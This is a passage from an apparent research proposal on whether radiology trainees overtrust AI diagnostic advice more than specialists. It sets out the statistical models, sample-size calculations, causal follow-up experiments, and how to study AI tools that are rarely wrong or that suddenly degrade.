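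The main analysis then uses the belief errors from the two sittings:

belief error = a + b × trainee + c × human adviser + d × trainee × human adviser + doctor's own adjustment + chance

"Trainee" is 1 for trainees and 0 for specialists, and "human adviser" is 1 in the sitting with the radiologist's advice and 0 in the sitting with the AI's. The number a is the specialists' belief error about the AI, and b is how much higher the trainees' error is. Novice overtrust requires both b and the trainees' own error, a + b, to be positive. If a is −20 and b is +10, for example, trainees think more highly of the AI than specialists do but still underrate it. The number d is the change in the difference between the groups when the adviser is human. If d is close to zero, trainees overrate human advice just as much. If d cancels out b, their overtrust is specific to AI.

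For accepting wrong advice, the equation works on single X-rays:

log-odds of accepting = the same four terms + e × hard X-ray + doctor's adjustment + X-ray's adjustment

The analysis should also let the difference between trainees and specialists vary from one X-ray to another, since years of training help more with some X-rays than with others.

The researchers run both analyses twice, first without skill and then with it. Without skill, b shows whether trainees overtrust AI more than specialists do, which is the practical question. With skill included, b compares trainees and specialists who are equally good at reading X-rays. If the difference disappears, low skill probably accounts for it. If it remains, the cause is more likely to be another difference between the groups, such as age or experience with AI tools. Treating the average score from the two tests as a perfect measure of skill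 would leave some of the effect of skill in b, so the model has to estimate skill and its uncertainty together.

Before collecting data, the researchers should run the whole analysis on simulated data in which novices do not overtrust the AI. They simulate 1,000 studies in which trainees read X-rays worse than specialists do but both groups have the same beliefs about the AI. By the usual standard of statistical significance, about 50 of these studies should show a difference by chance. If 200 do, the analysis is producing the difference. Greenberg and Cobeta showed with simulations that noisy tests, limits on the scale and cautious guessing can each produce a Dunning-Kruger pattern, so the simulated data should include all three. The researchers then add a real difference of 10 points and check that the analysis finds it about 80% of the time.

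### How many doctors the study needs

Suppose the researchers want to detect a difference between trainees who accept 45% of wrong advice and specialists who accept 35%. These rates are realistic. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was wrong and 48% when it was right. For an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% level, the formula is:

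trials per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.45 × 0.55 + 0.35 × 0.65] ÷ (0.45 − 0.35)² ≈ 372

This assumes that all 372 trials are independent, as if each came from a different doctor. If each doctor provides ten, the trials overlap in what they reveal, because someone who accepted one wrong answer is more likely to accept the next. The intraclass correlation measures this overlap. It is the share of the variation in acceptance that comes from lasting differences between people. At 0.2, the researchers must multiply the number of trials by:

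1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8

That makes about 1,040 trials, or 104 doctors in each group. The table shows how the number changes with other assumptions.

| Usable wrong answers per doctor | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 104 | 134 | 194 |
| 10 | 71 | 104 | 171 |
| 20 | 54 | 89 | 160 |

Showing each doctor twenty wrong answers instead of ten doubles their work but only slightly reduces the number of doctors needed, especially when doctors differ a lot from one another. The assumed correlation of 0.2 could be too low. *Bridging the experience gap*, a study of anesthesiologists working with and without AI, found correlations between 0.40 and 0.44, but these were for the quality of the doctors' answers. A pilot should measure the correlation for acceptance of wrong advice.

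The study can test for overtrust only when a participant's first answer is right and the AI's advice is wrong. With 16 wrong AI answers in a sitting, trainees who are right 75% of the time will have about 12 such cases, and specialists about 14. With only ten wrong AI answers, trainees would have seven or eight.

The X-rays are a sample too, and adding doctors can't make up for having too few X-rays. Suppose the true difference between trainees and specialists varies between X-rays with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If every doctor saw wrong advice on the same 16 X-rays, the study would need about 205 doctors per group. Choosing the X-rays at random instead spreads the wrong advice across all 128, provided that the researchers also vary which set of 64 goes with which adviser. The study then needs about 111 doctors per group, and recruiting 120 leaves a little room for dropouts.

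That is also enough for the main outcome. When Kovach and colleagues asked people to estimate an AI's accuracy without having told them what it was, the answers had a standard deviation of 22 points. With the same spread, a study with 77 doctors per group could detect a 10-point difference in belief error, and one with 120 per group could detect an 8-point difference.

The study needs even fewer doctors if each one works with both advisers. Suppose the 10-point difference in accepting wrong advice exists only for the AI. Comparing each doctor's responses to the two advisers removes the effect of her general willingness to accept advice, provided that willingness is the same for both. About 60 doctors per group are then enough to show that the difference depends on the adviser, compared with about 417 per group if each doctor worked with only one.

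### Finding the cause

Even a clear result would not show that inexperience causes overtrust, because specialists are also older than trainees, chose to stay in the profession and may have seen AI tools fail at work. Kahn and colleagues face the same problem with their West Point cadets, whose military training was not randomly assigned. They acknowledge that they can't prove the training made the cadets better at using AI.

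To test what causes overtrust, the researchers can add a second experiment with medical students who have little experience reading X-rays. They assign each student at random to one of four courses of equal length: reading chest X-rays, how AI programs make mistakes, both, or an unrelated topic. If students overtrust AI because they can't judge its answers, learning to read X-rays should reduce their belief error. If they overtrust it because they don't know how it fails, the course on AI mistakes should reduce the error instead.

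How often students accept wrong advice would be a misleading measure of these courses. A student who gets better at reading X-rays has good reason to follow the AI less, even if her opinion of it has not changed. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) shows how skill at the task and judgment of the AI's advice can be confused. Its experiment compared people who had received help in judging their own confidence with people who had not. Those who got the help more often chose the more confident answer, whether it was their own or the AI's, and their final answers were more accurate than the AI's. But their first answers were already right 78% of the time, against 75% for the AI, so better judgment of advice explains only part of their success.

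The wording of the AI lesson also needs care. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, researchers randomly assigned 175 students to three groups, labeled "20%-wrong", "80%-correct" and "no-info". The first two labels describe the same AI, so if a warning about errors lowers people's estimates more than an equivalent statement about accuracy, it has made them more suspicious without telling them anything more. The X-ray study can detect this because it compares beliefs with the truth, and would show that a lesson that moves students' estimates from 10 points too high to 10 points too low has not improved their judgment.

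A short course will probably have a smaller effect than years of practice. Detecting a drop in wrong-advice acceptance from 45% to 40% takes about four times as many people as detecting a 10-point difference. With ten usable wrong answers per student and a correlation of 0.2, the researchers would need about 428 students with each lesson and 428 without it. Each student counts in both comparisons, so the total is about 856, or 214 in each of the four groups.

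### When the AI is rarely wrong

An AI that is wrong on a quarter of X-rays makes the study affordable, but it is unlike many tools that doctors would use. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, similarly notes that the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues used a simulated AI, so its figures don't carry over directly to medical practice.

An AI's accuracy affects how people use it. In one experiment in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people searched pictures for a target letter while a simulated AI drew boxes around likely targets. As the AI became more accurate, people did better overall but more often accepted a box around the wrong letter. People who overestimated a poor AI did much worse when it missed a target, apparently because they had stopped searching carefully. A study with a 75% accurate AI might therefore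 find little overtrust in people who would check almost none of a more accurate AI's outputs.

Most of these measurements fail, though, when the AI is right 98% of the time. Nobody can state a chance above 100%, so participants can overestimate the AI's accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. The bonus hardly rewards accuracy either, since a doctor who says 100% instead of 98% lowers her chance of winning by only 0.04 percentage points. It would help to ask how often the AI makes mistakes instead, on a scale from one in 10 to one in 10,000. Someone who expects one error in 1,000 X-rays when the true rate is one in 50 underestimates the error rate twentyfold, which this scale would show clearly.

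Decisions are harder to study. A trainee would need to read about 670 X-rays to see ten wrong AI answers that contradicted her own correct ones. Researchers could instead show each trainee 50 X-rays, with one wrong AI answer placed at random, and recruit many more trainees. Because each trainee would contribute only one trial, the trials would be independent, and the study would need 372 usable trials per group. But a quarter of the trainees will get that X-ray wrong by themselves, so each group would need about 500 trainees. Few countries have that many first-year radiology trainees available, so the researchers would probably have to switch to a more common skill, such as programming or bookkeeping.

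*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a mathematical study of AI that is good at some tasks and bad at others, proves that within its model, knowing where an AI fails becomes less valuable as the AI gets more reliable. If an AI is right 98% of the time, a trainee who thinks it is always right will usually make the same decisions as one who knows its true accuracy. Her mistake becomes serious if the AI breaks down and she doesn't notice.

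Schlicker and colleagues gave physicians advice from an AI whose accuracy fell from 90% to zero. The physicians' accuracy with its help fell from 81% to 58%. Only 12.5% mentioned afterward that the AI had become less reliable, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly about changes. Those who answered before seeing the advice became less confident in their first answers, although those answers had not become less accurate. They seem to have blamed themselves for some of the disagreements the AI caused. The researchers found no effect of experience, but fewer than a quarter of the 48 participants were experienced physicians, so the study could easily have missed one.

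The X-ray study could add a third sitting with a breakdown of this kind. The AI's accuracy starts at 98% and drops to 60% at a random point, and doctors estimate it after every ten X-rays. Specialists should notice the drop sooner than trainees, because they can recognize more of the AI's errors. To find out whether trainees are slower than their limited skill explains, the researchers can calculate how soon a person with a trainee's skill could have noticed, given how often the AI's answers began to differ from hers.
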